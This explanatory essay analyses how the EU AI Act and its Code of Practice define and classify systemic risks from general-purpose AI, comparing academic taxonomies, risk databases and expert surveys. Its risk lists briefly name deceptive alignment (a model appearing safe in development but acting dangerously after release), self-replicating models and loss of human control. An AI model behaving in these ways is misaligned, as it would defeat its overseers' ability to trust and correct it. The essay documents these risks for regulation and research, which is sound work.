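# Building taxonomies of systemic risk for general-purpose AI regulation

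## Reading the AI Act's definition of systemic risk

A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many products. The large language models behind chatbots are the usual example. The European Union regulates these models under the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act's duties for these models fall on the provider, the company or body that develops a model and places it on the EU market. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the providers.

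Providers of models "with systemic risk" have extra duties. Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, they must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, "including their sources". The European Commission's Q&A page, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), also lists model evaluations, reports of serious incidents and adequate cybersecurity among these duties. A provider that fails to comply can be fined up to 3% of its global annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

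The words "including their sources" matter to anyone drawing up a list of risks. A risk category is a kind of possible harm, such as large-scale discrimination. A risk source is a factor that can cause or contribute to a harm, such as biased training data. One source can contribute to several categories of risk, and most categories have several sources. A provider needs the category to judge how bad the harm would be, and the source to know what to test and fix.

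The AI Act defines systemic risk in one abstract sentence, without specifying any particular harm, cause or measure of size, so two competent teams could start from it and end with different lists of risks. Researchers and the drafters of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice have therefore written taxonomies, which are structured sets of categories with definitions, so that different people can sort the same cases the same way.

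### The tests in Article 3(65)

The definition is point 65 of the EU AI Act's *Article 3*. A risk has to pass three tests to count as systemic:

- It must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
- It must have "a significant impact on the Union market". This can happen through the models' reach, or through actual or foreseeable harm to one of five protected interests: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole.
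- It must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the provider, through the companies that build products on the model, to the people who use those products.

The first test depends on two other definitions in the same article. Point 64 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This threshold is relative to other models, so it rises whenever a more capable one appears. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that the Commission has no fixed level of capability in mind. Point 2 defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, so risk is a matter of degree.

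The market test fits awkwardly with interests such as fundamental rights. On a narrow reading, an injury to dignity or democracy would count only once it affected commerce. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, a paper for the 2026 FAccT conference, suggest that the wording may stem from the Act's legal basis, a treaty article that lets the EU harmonise its internal market. They prefer a broad reading, in which EU law, including fundamental rights, constitutes the market. They admit that the text does not settle the matter, and they want a future revision to drop the test. In practice, the test may exclude little, because most large-scale social harms will carry some economic cost. For example, biased hiring tools put the wrong people in jobs, and biased credit scores keep capital from some borrowers.

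Recital 110, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, comes closest to a list. (Recitals are the explanatory preamble of an EU law; they guide its interpretation but create no duties.) Its examples include:

- major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors
- easier access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities
- models that copy themselves
- harmful bias and discrimination
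- disinformation
- a chain reaction that could affect an entire city

The recital also names factors that influence these risks, including misuse, a model's autonomy and its access to tools. It therefore mixes harms with their causes. For example, a disrupted power grid is a harm, while the ability to self-replicate is a property of a model that may lead to one. A risk register copied from the recital would count some risks twice.

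### What the computing threshold does

*Article 51*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (a computer's basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can change the threshold. Public discussion often treats the threshold as if it were the definition of systemic risk.

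All of this selects models without defining risks. The operation count is the same whether the provider should worry about pathogens or about biased hiring advice. The count is also a rough way to select models, and *Recital 111*, on the AI Act Service Desk, describes training computation as only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

A provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold can contest its classification as a model with systemic risk. According to the European Commission, the provider may use benchmark results to show that its model is not among the most advanced, but it may not rely on its safeguards, because a model with mitigations still poses risks that the provider must keep assessing. Hacker and colleagues instead read the Act as making high-impact capabilities necessary but not sufficient, so a model with near-perfect guardrails might not qualify.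 The Commission's reading seems stronger, because guardrails can fail and the duty to mitigate risks would defeat its own purpose if it ended once a provider had mitigated them. However, the Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

ESM3, a model that designs proteins, illustrates the gap between selecting models and defining risks. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) judged that it could ease four of the seven steps towards a biological attack. Other researchers doubt that today's biological tools add much real-world risk, but the legal result does not depend on this estimate. ESM3's training took about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold. The model also does not produce human language, images or video, the outputs by which the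 Commission's guidelines recognise a general-purpose model. Its provider therefore has no duty under Article 55 to assess this harm, even though recital 110 names it.

### The older meaning in finance

Economists used the term "systemic risk" long before AI regulators did, and with a different meaning. George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott's 2003 definition, which Hacker and colleagues quote, refers to "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". In 2008, Steven Schwarcz added the mechanism, in which one event sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets. In the classic case, the bank runs of the 1930s, local failures spread through the financial system.

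In the financial sense, a risk is systemic because of the links between the parts of a system, whereas the AI Act looks at how capable a single part is. A risk can therefore fit one definition but not the other. If one group used a frontier model to build a weapon and killed thousands of people, that could well be a systemic risk under the Act, though no chain of institutions had failed. If hundreds of banks used similar, mediocre credit models that all misjudged the same shock on the same day, a financial economist would immediately recognise a systemic risk. But this case fits poorly with the Act's first test, because nothing about it is specific to the most advanced models. Only the chain reaction at the end of recital 110 clearly resembles the financial idea. Tech Policy Press' *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* objects that the Act treats systemic risk as a stable regulatory concept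 when specialists still contest it.

### What "specific to" excludes

Most disagreement about which harms belong on a list stems from how to interpret two words in the first test. Hacker and colleagues distinguish three ways to read them.

The category reading excludes any kind of harm that weaker models also cause. This rules out discrimination and hallucination (the production of false or misleading information), since older models do both. But older models can also give some help with cyberattacks, disinformation and even bioterrorism, so this reading would exclude much of what recital 110 lists, which is a good reason to think the legislators did not intend it.

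On the level reading, a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities if the most advanced models make it markedly more probable or severe than weaker models do. CBRN risk qualifies if a frontier model gives an attacker significantly more help than an old one. This reading fits the definition of risk in Article 3(2) and the statement in recital 110 that systemic risks increase with model capabilities.

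On the broadest reading, the most advanced models need only have the capability in question, even if other models share it. The ability to produce text would then be enough, so discrimination and hallucination would both easily qualify as systemic risks. Hacker and colleagues would like this result but conclude that the law does not support it. Article 51 ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and computation, which makes little sense if any text generator has them. Hacker and colleagues hold that the level reading prevails, and it does look like the best fit.

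Discrimination does not fit the definition easily. The research that Hacker and colleagues review is mixed. Training on human feedback can reduce some explicit bias in larger models, but implicit bias seems to grow with size in the Llama and GPT families. They conclude that discrimination still qualifies, largely because people use advanced models more widely and trust them more. This step is weaker than they suggest. The definition covers wide use separately, in its market test, and a model's popularity is not obviously one of its capabilities. Their argument therefore depends on people using and trusting these models because they are so capable, which is plausible but needs evidence.

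Hallucination is harder to classify as a systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues cite one comparison in which the rate was 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. These models are old, but the trend matters more than the exact rates. If better models err less often, the probability of harm falls. Its severity might rise, because a fluent falsehood with plausible references is more likely to persuade someone to act on it. Hacker and colleagues call this argument from severity "a narrow road" to recognition. The level reading can therefore exclude a harm that is very large in absolute terms because weaker models are as bad or worse.

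The comparison also has no fixed baseline, because nobody has specified how large a difference counts as "markedly" or which weaker model to measure against. When cheaper models catch up with the frontier, the difference shrinks even though the danger stays the same or grows. Hacker and colleagues describe a related "moving target problem", in which a model loses its classification because a newer one has appeared, although its own risks and uses haven't changed.

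### An alternative, and the Digital Services Act

Hacker and colleagues propose to define systemic risk without reference to the most advanced models. They draw four criteria from definitions in finance, nuclear safety and complexity science: the scale and scope of the damage; collective harm that exceeds the sum of individual injuries; potential irreversibility; and complexity, meaning connections through which a failure can cascade in ways nobody can fully predict.

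They then separate four levels at which such a risk can arise:

- **Single model.** Many services depend on one model, so that its biases turn up in hiring, lending and content moderation at once.
- **Several models.** Models with similar training data or designs fail together, for instance when trading systems all sell in a crisis.
- **Model and platform.** A platform amplifies what a model produces. Their example is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which generated sexual images of people without their consent.
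- **Model and institution.** A public body or a bank builds a model into its decisions, as when predictive policing turns old biases into new patrol routes.

The last three levels restore the links between parts, which the AI Act's definition leaves out. The paper tests the scheme by assessing three contested harms under it, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The results were as follows.

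| Harm | DSA | AI Act | Their framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | Covered expressly | Covered, on mixed evidence | Systemic |
| Hallucination | Covered where a very large platform or search engine builds in the model | Doubtful | Systemic when it pollutes information at scale |
| Climate and environmental damage | Not named, but the wording is broad enough | Covered, because advanced models use disproportionate energy and water | Systemic |

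Counting environmental harm as a systemic risk stretches the AI Act's definition somewhat, because the definition requires a risk specific to what the model can do, and energy use comes from building and running a capable model. In the last column, all three kinds of harm pass. The paper does exclude isolated cases, such as ChatGPT's false claim linking a Norwegian man to child murder, as long as they remain exceptional. But because none of the three kinds fails, the exercise shows why some harms count as systemic risks without showing that the criteria can keep a list short.

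Their case for the DSA is stronger. The DSA applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and its Article 34 lists what they must assess: illegal content; fundamental rights; civic discourse, elections and public security; and gender-based violence, public health and the protection of minors. It has no "most advanced" condition, so an old platform remains covered as long as it has enough users. It also has no market test, although it is based on the same treaty article as the AI Act.

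The paper reports that the DSA never defines systemic risk, and that critics say this leaves the meaning to political pressure and bargaining with the platforms. The DSA also covers AI models only where a large platform or search engine has built them in. It uses the number of users to decide who has duties, and a list to decide which harms they must look for. The AI Act could borrow this separation, since it uses the phrase "most advanced" to decide both. Hacker and colleagues would take thresholds for computation, capability or company size out of the definition of risk and keep them as explicit policy choices, made to spare small firms or to give a clear line.

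### Room for providers, and the case for a flexible text

Under Article 55, the provider makes the first assessment and so is the first to interpret the definition. The Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* summarises a 2025 paper in which the legal researcher Theodoros Karathanasis considers whether providers will exploit this. He finds the definition ambiguous and repetitive. "High-impact" refers to where a risk comes from and "significant impact" refers to how far it extends, but the similar wording makes them easy to confuse. He then examines the categories in the Code of Practice against five factors: market impact, societal impact, the two combined, propagation, and dependence on context. The worry is that a provider could concede that a risk is significant but deny that it is "systemic", or argue that it fits none of the listed categories.

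This is an argument from incentives, and the summary gives no example of a provider doing it. The ambiguity also creates a risk for companies that read the text narrowly, because the Commission may disagree, and it can demand information, run its own evaluations and impose fines. That risk may be small for harms in which the Commission shows little interest.

The best defence of a loose definition is that the set of models posing systemic risk can change. In a later version of its questions and answers, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the European Commission explains that this set may change with the state of the art and with "potential societal adaptation to increasingly advanced models". A capability that is dangerous when it is new may be manageable once hospitals, banks and software companies have prepared for it, and duties fixed in 2024 would have continued to bind models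 that no longer warranted them. According to Recital 111, a model's full range of capabilities may also be understood only after its release.

This is a good argument for a movable threshold, but a weaker one for leaving the harms unnamed. The legislators could have listed kinds of harm, marked the list as open, and still let the Commission adjust which models fall under the definition, which is roughly how the DSA works.

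### Changes since 2024

The Act's first revision, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July 2026 and left the definition's wording unchanged. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows no change to points 2, 64 or 65 of Article 3, and the threshold of 10^25 operations is also unchanged. The National Law Review notes that the duties on systemic risk kept their original timetable, while those for many high-risk AI systems were delayed.

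The revision instead addressed the kind of harm in the Grok case by banning AI systems made to produce intimate images without consent, along with systems that foreseeably produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. The ban doesn't require anyone to show that the harm is specific to the most advanced models.

The Commission's explanations of systemic risk have changed more than the law has. In December 2024, its questions and answers listed "harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale" as an example of systemic risk, alongside weapons development and loss of control. By March 2025, the Commission had removed that example but kept the other two. Its July 2025 guidelines described systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models, whereas the Act describes them as specific to "high-impact capabilities".

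Some of the people who negotiated the Act objected at the time. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission's vice-president, they protested that a draft of the Code of Practice made assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary, and wrote that "this was never the intention". Courts give limited weight to what negotiators say after a law is adopted. But recital 110 supports their reading, because it still names discrimination and threats to democratic values, and the Commission cannot amend it by changing a web page.

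## Drawing a list of risks from published research

One way to fill in a definition that names no harms is to collect the harms that researchers have already described. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They found 1,781 documents, kept 86, and used them to identify 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources of that risk. Risto Uuk, the lead author, heads EU policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. He also contributed to the process that brought the systemic risk rules into the AI Act, according to the announcement of his talk *Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*.

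### The search

The team wanted to know how academics characterise systemic risks from AI. They took their search terms from the Act, including the examples in recital 110, and from a first reading of eight main works. Three terms described the technology ("artificial intelligence", "artificial general intelligence" and "general purpose AI"), and twenty described the scale of the harm, such as "systemic risk", "catastrophic harm" and "societal impact".

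In May 2024, the researchers tried two ways of combining these terms. The first search string matched documents that contained the words separately, such as "structural" in one place and "risk" in another. The second matched only phrases, such as "structural risk". Three reviewers independently judged the relevance of results from Web of Science, Scopus and MyHein, part of the legal database HeinOnline, by their titles. They started with the newest documents because they did not know how each database ranks results by relevance. They found 64 of 478 documents relevant (13.4%) with the first string and 143 of 576 (24.8%) with the second, so the researchers used the second.

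The trial shows that phrases bring in less irrelevant material, but not how many relevant works they miss, and that number may be large. Of the eight works in the first reading, only Nathalie Smuha's 2021 article on societal harm from AI is among the final 86. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, is one of the missing works. It is a preprint, as are several of the others, and the three databases mostly cover journals, conference proceedings and law reviews. The search would also miss a study of biased hiring software unless its author happened to call the problem a "societal harm" or something similar.

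After removing duplicates, the team had 1,452 documents. The three reviewers each screened every title and abstract and settled disagreements by discussion. They checked the remaining 112 documents in full and included 86. They dropped most of the other 26 because they judged that these did not discuss risks, and a few because they were not about AI or not about large-scale harm. Some of these decisions look debatable. The reviewers dropped a paper on "failure modes" for machine learning because it "did not discuss risks", but kept one on the danger of finding an alien AI during the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

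The team then read the 86 papers quickly and noted the risks and sources in each, a method they call a rapid review. They had also started a full coding, in which researchers label the relevant passages one by one and build categories from the labels, but left it for the next version.

The papers are also rather old for the purpose. Of the 86, 52 date from 2022 or earlier, and ChatGPT only came out in November 2022. Much of this literature is therefore about AI in general or imagined future systems, with little about the models that the Act regulates.

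### Thirteen categories and fifty sources

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Control | AI acting against human interests, for instance because its goals differ from what people intended |
| Democracy | Erosion of democratic processes and of trust in institutions |
| Discrimination | Inequality and bias on a large scale |
| Economy | Disruption of the labour market, wealth inequality, financial instability, exploitation of workers |
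| Environment | Climate change and pollution |
| Fundamental rights | Large-scale violation of rights and freedoms |
| Governance | Failures of regulation and oversight, because AI is complex and changes fast |
| Harms to non-humans | Large-scale harm to animals; the development of AI capable of suffering |
| Information | Large-scale influence on communication and on how people form beliefs |
| Irreversible change | Lasting damage to social structures, cultural norms and relationships |
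| Power | Concentration of military, economic or political power in those who control AI |
| Security | Threats to national and international security, including cyber warfare and arms races |
| Warfare | AI amplifying the effects or failures of nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons |

Uuk and colleagues list the risk categories in alphabetical order because they describe what academics discuss and decline to judge how plausible or important any of the risks is. Inclusion in the table means only that at least one of the 86 papers discusses the risk. The table also doesn't show how many papers mention each category.

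The team adopted the Act's definition but in practice read it as "large-scale societal risks". This reading drops the condition that a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It also includes harms that the Act may not cover, such as harms to animals or to machines that suffer, since neither is among the Act's five protected interests.

The 50 sources are also in alphabetical order. They fall roughly into seven kinds:

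- what models can do, such as modifying pathogens, persuading people or automating jobs
- faults in models and data, such as biased training data, false output and weakness against manipulated inputs
- goals and autonomy, including "deceptive alignment", where a model seems safe in development but behaves dangerously after release
- human habits, above all trusting a model's output without checking it
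- competition, between companies racing to release models and between states
- dependence and connection, as when many services rely on one model or when a fault spreads through a network
- gaps in knowledge and law, such as harm that is hard to measure or responsibility that is hard to assign

The paper gives a provider useful raw material, but it has no table linking the sources of risk to the categories. Some links are obvious, such as the one between energy-intensive training and environmental harm. But "opaque AI networks" and "dual-use nature" could each lead to almost any category, so the provider has to work out the link. Many of the sources are also beyond a provider's control. A provider can clean its training data or test whether its model helps with pathogens, but it can do little about rivalry between states.

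The figure of 50 is also only a rough count, because some entries overlap. "Ability to persuade" is listed separately from "widespread use of persuasion tools", and "AI objectives misaligned with human intentions" separately from "indifference to human values". Another entry is titled "limitations in model generative accuracy" but describes deepfakes, which are dangerous because they are convincing, not because they are inaccurate. Fuller coding would probably have caught this.

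### Testing the list as a taxonomy

*A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013), a common guide to building taxonomies, defines a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, each divided into categories that do not overlap and that together cover every case. A useful taxonomy should also be short enough to grasp, detailed enough to tell cases apart, and open to new categories. It should be explanatory too, so that someone who knows how an item is classified also knows something about the item.

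Their method starts with the taxonomy's purpose, because a buyer and an engineer would sort the same computers differently. Next, the researchers decide what conditions must be met before they stop. Then they work in rounds, in some grouping similar real cases and naming the groups, and in others starting from concepts and looking for cases that fit. After each round they check whether every category contains at least one case, and whether they had to add, merge or split anything. If they did, they do another round. Uuk and colleagues planned to refine their list this way, drawing also on a later revision of the method in *An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2021), so it's fair to test the 13 categories only as a first draft.

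Suppose that hackers working for a foreign government use an advanced model to break into the networks of several European hospitals. Operations stop, ambulances turn back, and patients die. The attack fits "Security", whose description mentions cyber warfare, and "Fundamental rights", since the patients had a right to life. It also fits "Democracy" if people lose trust in public institutions, and it might fit "Economy" if the costs are large enough. Someone going by the names alone might pick "Warfare", but its description covers only nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Two careful people could easily put this attack in different categories.

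The list has no category for harm to public health, the most obvious harm in this case, or for disruption of critical sectors. Recital 110 names both, and Uuk and colleagues repeat them when they summarise the recital. The gap is easy to close by adding rows to the flat list, so in that sense the list passes the test of being open to new categories.

The overlap is harder to fix, because all 13 categories belong to a single dimension. A taxonomy with several dimensions could record who acted (a state) in one, the means (a cyberattack) in another and the harm (deaths and lost care) in a third. The attack would then have one place in each of the first two. It might still cause several kinds of harm, so the third dimension would need a rule for choosing the main one.

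"Governance" has a different problem because it reads more like a cause than a harm. A regulator's failure doesn't necessarily hurt anyone in itself, but it allows other harms to happen. The list of sources also includes "rapid development outpacing regulation", which is nearly the same thing. Society does seem to suffer when a state can't enforce its own laws, but that harm would largely fall under "Democracy", which already covers the loss of trust in institutions. "Irreversible change" is also an odd category of harm, because harms in most of the other categories could be reversible or irreversible. Hacker and colleagues instead treat irreversibility as a criterion for calling a risk systemic, which seems more appropriate.

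Overlap between categories does little damage in a list that people consult for ideas, but it becomes a problem when someone wants to count risks, compare companies' reports or attach a legal duty to a category. Other lists have overlapping categories too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, which it describes as "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive".

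### Stated limits and the missing second version

Uuk and colleagues acknowledge many of these weaknesses. They searched few databases, many of the documents had not been peer reviewed, and they chose their keywords after a brief, unstructured reading. They add that the screening involved subjective judgement and that a fuller review might reveal more risks.

The review left out blogs, websites, newspapers and speeches because its authors wanted to know how academics use the term "systemic risk" and had not found such sources informative. They do not list this exclusion among the review's limits. It probably made little difference for financial risk. They dropped an item on the International Monetary Fund's view of generative AI in finance, but several of the 86 papers they included deal with AI and financial stability. The exclusion probably matters more for cyberattacks and biological weapons,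 because AI companies publish tests of their newest models on their own websites, often before academics have studied those models. These tests are some of the most relevant evidence for the Act's purposes.

No second version of the paper seems to have appeared. The undated announcement of Uuk's talk repeats the figures of 1,781, 86, 13 and 50 and still describes the taxonomy as "early findings".

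### Other starting points

A regulator or company that wants broader coverage could begin with the AI Risk Repository, a public database that Slattery, Saeri and colleagues introduced in *The AI Risk Repository* (2024). They collected existing classifications of AI risk and copied out each risk as it appeared in the source. The March 2026 version, described in *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), holds 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. Uuk and Slattery are co-authors of both the Repository and Uuk's taxonomy.

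The Repository classifies each risk under two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI causes the risk, whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains, which range from privacy to environmental harm. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the database also includes government and industry reports. It is useful for checking a list of risks for gaps, because the documents in an earlier version mentioned, on average, only 8 of the 24 subdomains. But it covers AI risks of every size, so anyone using it for the AI Act would have to pick out the systemic ones.

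How often a risk comes up in published research is a poor guide to how serious it is. "Competitive dynamics", meaning races between developers or states that lead to unsafe releases, made up about 1% of the risks in that earlier version, but experts rated it among the most severe in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The 272 experts rated the 24 subdomains over three rounds in late 2025, and could revise their ratings after seeing one another's ratings and reasons. On a severity scale from 1 to 5, competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks all scored 3.49, followed by concentration of power at 3.47 and false information at 3.44.

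These differences are too small to support an order of priority among the five. The experts also gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody takes additional measures. A catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which are not equivalent. Saeri and colleagues present the numbers as a summary of what experts believe and don't claim that they match real-world frequencies. The ranking also mixes causes and harms, because the list of risks does. Saeri and colleagues concede that a model that helps someone build a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", although the Repository's team assigned each risk to the single most relevant subdomain.

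Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, similarly complain that some of the Repository's domains, such as "AI system safety, failures and limitations", can also be causes. Their catalogue is for people who build models or write technical standards. It covers each stage of a model's development and use, from training data to monitoring after release, and describes what can go wrong and what might help. They suggest using it as a checklist and have put it in the public domain so that standards bodies can copy it.

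In an appendix, Gipiškis and colleagues propose separate taxonomies for harms and for sources of risk. One dimension separates the failure of a single part from failures that arise when parts interact. Their example of the second kind is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms that each worked as intended helped to cause a brief collapse of the stock market. Failures of this kind are close to what systemic risk means in finance. But they conclude that there is no obvious best way to organise a list of sources and that completeness matters more. I expect that is right for an engineer looking for things that could go wrong. A regulator has to care more about the categories, because companies need to know which harms they must assess.

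Sometimes a much shorter list is better. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 safety measures, using only four broad categories from the Act: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, CBRN risks, and bias and discrimination. If each expert judges every measure against every category, each makes 108 judgements, compared with 351 for thirteen categories. The survey came out eight days before the taxonomy and includes disruption of critical sectors, which the taxonomy lacks. Loss of control is not among the four categories, so the results can't show which measures experts would choose against it.

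## Turning a list of risks into duties for AI companies

A list that companies must work through has to be shorter than one for researchers, because each entry takes companies money and staff time. The EU's Code of Practice went from six risks in its first draft in November 2024 to four in its final version in July 2025. The Code is a voluntary text that providers can use to show they meet their duties under the AI Act. Only the safety and security chapter, one of three, is specific to models with systemic risk. Appendix 1 of that chapter is the closest thing the EU has to an official taxonomy of systemic risks.

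### How the Code came about and what signing does

The AI Office chose independent experts to lead four working groups, three of which dealt with systemic risk. About 1,000 stakeholders from industry, universities, civil society and governments took part, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). They sent 354 written submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. Participants had only two weeks to comment on the first draft, and the second appeared three weeks after comments closed.

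The European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies that sign can rely on the chapter to comply with the Act's rules on systemic risk. A summary by the law firm AKD, *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), adds that signatories can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that comply in another way. But signing does not protect a company from enforcement. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues state in the final chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A provider that does not sign still has all the duties in Article 55 and must show by other means that it meets them.

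In a note in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the AI Office pointed out that "systemic risk" must mean the same thing for all providers, including those that never sign the Code, and that the list of risks might therefore belong in official guidelines. The list stayed in the Code, so only signatories are committed to assessing the four named risks, even though the definition in Article 3(65) binds every provider of a model with systemic risk.

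### From six risks to four

Under the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), signatories would have treated six risks as systemic:

- cyber offence, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities
- help with CBRN weapons
- loss of control over powerful autonomous models
- automated AI research and development, which could make progress faster and less predictable
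- large-scale persuasion and manipulation, including disinformation
- large-scale illegal discrimination

The drafters had not yet settled how to decide whether a risk is systemic, and they asked participants which criteria to use. They also asked what to do about AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. They described risks along eight dimensions, including who drives the risk, whether anyone intends it, how fast it materialises and whether people can see it happening. These dimensions would have let someone record the actor, the intent and the course of an incident separately, which the 13 academic categories do not allow.

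In December, the drafters replaced most of these dimensions with criteria for selecting risks. Some came from the Act's definition. Others concerned the nature of the harm, such as whether it is irreversible. The rest were practical: major international frameworks should recognise the risk, a provider should be able to assess it, and someone should already have shown that at least parts of it can be assessed. The second draft had five risks, because automated AI research had become part of "loss of human oversight". Discrimination was still on the list, though the drafters now excluded intentional misuse.

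The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) removed discrimination from the mandatory list of risks. It became one of many "other types of risks for potential consideration", along with risks to privacy, the environment and democratic processes. A provider had to select such a risk only if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose the risk and the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

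The drafters said they had removed risks to concentrate on those specific to high-impact capabilities, and because they thought other laws dealt better with some of the removed risks. They named the AI Act's own chapters on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

The first reason has some merit, since the evidence that discrimination gets worse as models become more capable is mixed. But the drafters applied the same legal test in December and concluded that discrimination met it, and their note on the change cites no new evidence.

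Critics mainly attacked the second reason. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group CDT, argued that existing EU laws do not cover the risks to fundamental rights that arise from the models themselves. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) made the related point that existing safety frameworks trace these risks to how a developer pre-trains, sets up and fine-tunes a model.

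Their case seems persuasive to me for bias that a model learns in training. The rules on high-risk systems bind the company that sells a hiring tool, but that company may be unable to correct a bias in a model it licenses, and hundreds of other products may have the same bias. The drafters' argument is stronger for discrimination that depends on how an employer uses the tool, which the model's provider may never see. But their argument has since weakened, because the EU has postponed the duties for many high-risk AI systems.

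The final text partly reverses the demotion. When signatories look for further systemic risks, they must now draw on a list of examples that includes non-discrimination. The drafters also added a risk source, "capabilities that could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". Signatories must therefore look for such risks, but they still decide whether the risks are systemic.

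Manipulation stayed on the mandatory list, but its definition became narrower. The first draft had included misinformation, loss of trust in the media and the "oversimplification of knowledge". The final definition covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers, so it doesn't easily cover a model that misleads millions of people by accident.

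### What Appendix 1 contains

The appendix has four parts:

- **Types of risk.** There are five: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. The examples include major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of privacy, environmental harm, concentration of power, and harm to public mental health.
- **Nature of the risk.** Three essential characteristics repeat the tests in Article 3(65): specificity to high-impact capabilities, market impact and spread along the value chain. Six contributing characteristics describe risks that grow with capability, grow with reach, materialise quickly, set off further risks, are hard to reverse, or let a few actors or events cause disproportionate harm.
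- **Sources of risk.** The 37 sources comprise 14 capabilities, such as long-horizon planning; 10 propensities (a model's tendencies), such as discriminatory bias; and 13 affordances and contextual factors, such as access to tools and the number of users.
- **Specified systemic risks.** The four are CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

This structure separates risks from their sources much more clearly than recital 110 does, but the separation is incomplete. "Offensive cyber capabilities" is listed as a source and "cyber offence" as a risk, and CBRN also appears as both. The specified risks mostly describe ways of causing harm, while the five types describe who or what is harmed.

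That choice has a practical advantage. The attack on European hospitals that could fall under four or five of the academic categories is plainly cyber offence under the Code. It also threatens public health, safety and public security, but Samwald and colleagues accept that these types of risk overlap, and no duty depends on picking just one.

The contributing characteristics are less helpful because they have no weights and the appendix does not specify how many a risk needs to count as systemic. A provider could conclude that a risk with four of the six is not systemic, or that a risk with only one is.

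### The two routes in Measure 2.1

Measure 2.1 governs which risks a signatory has to assess. The four specified risks go straight onto the list for every model the chapter covers. For any other risk, the provider follows three steps:

1. It compiles a list of risks that could stem from the model and be systemic, starting from the five types. It takes into account research, incidents, what it knows about similar models, and information from the AI Office or its scientific panel.
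2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk on this list.
3. It decides, from that analysis, which of them are systemic.

Suppose a provider is about to release a model that is very good at writing software, and recruitment firms plan to use it to rank job applicants. The table shows how the measure applies to two risks.

| Question | Cyber offence | Large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|---|
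| Does the provider have to consider it? | Yes, as a specified risk | Yes, since non-discrimination is a listed example |
| What is its nature? | Irrelevant to whether it counts | Grows with reach; mixed evidence on capability; may be hard to reverse |
| What are its sources? | Irrelevant to whether it counts | Discriminatory bias, the number of users, unsuitable uses of the model |
| Is it systemic? | Yes, under the Code | The provider decides |
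| What follows? | Scenarios, analysis and a decision on whether the risk is acceptable | The same if the provider answers yes; otherwise the process ends |

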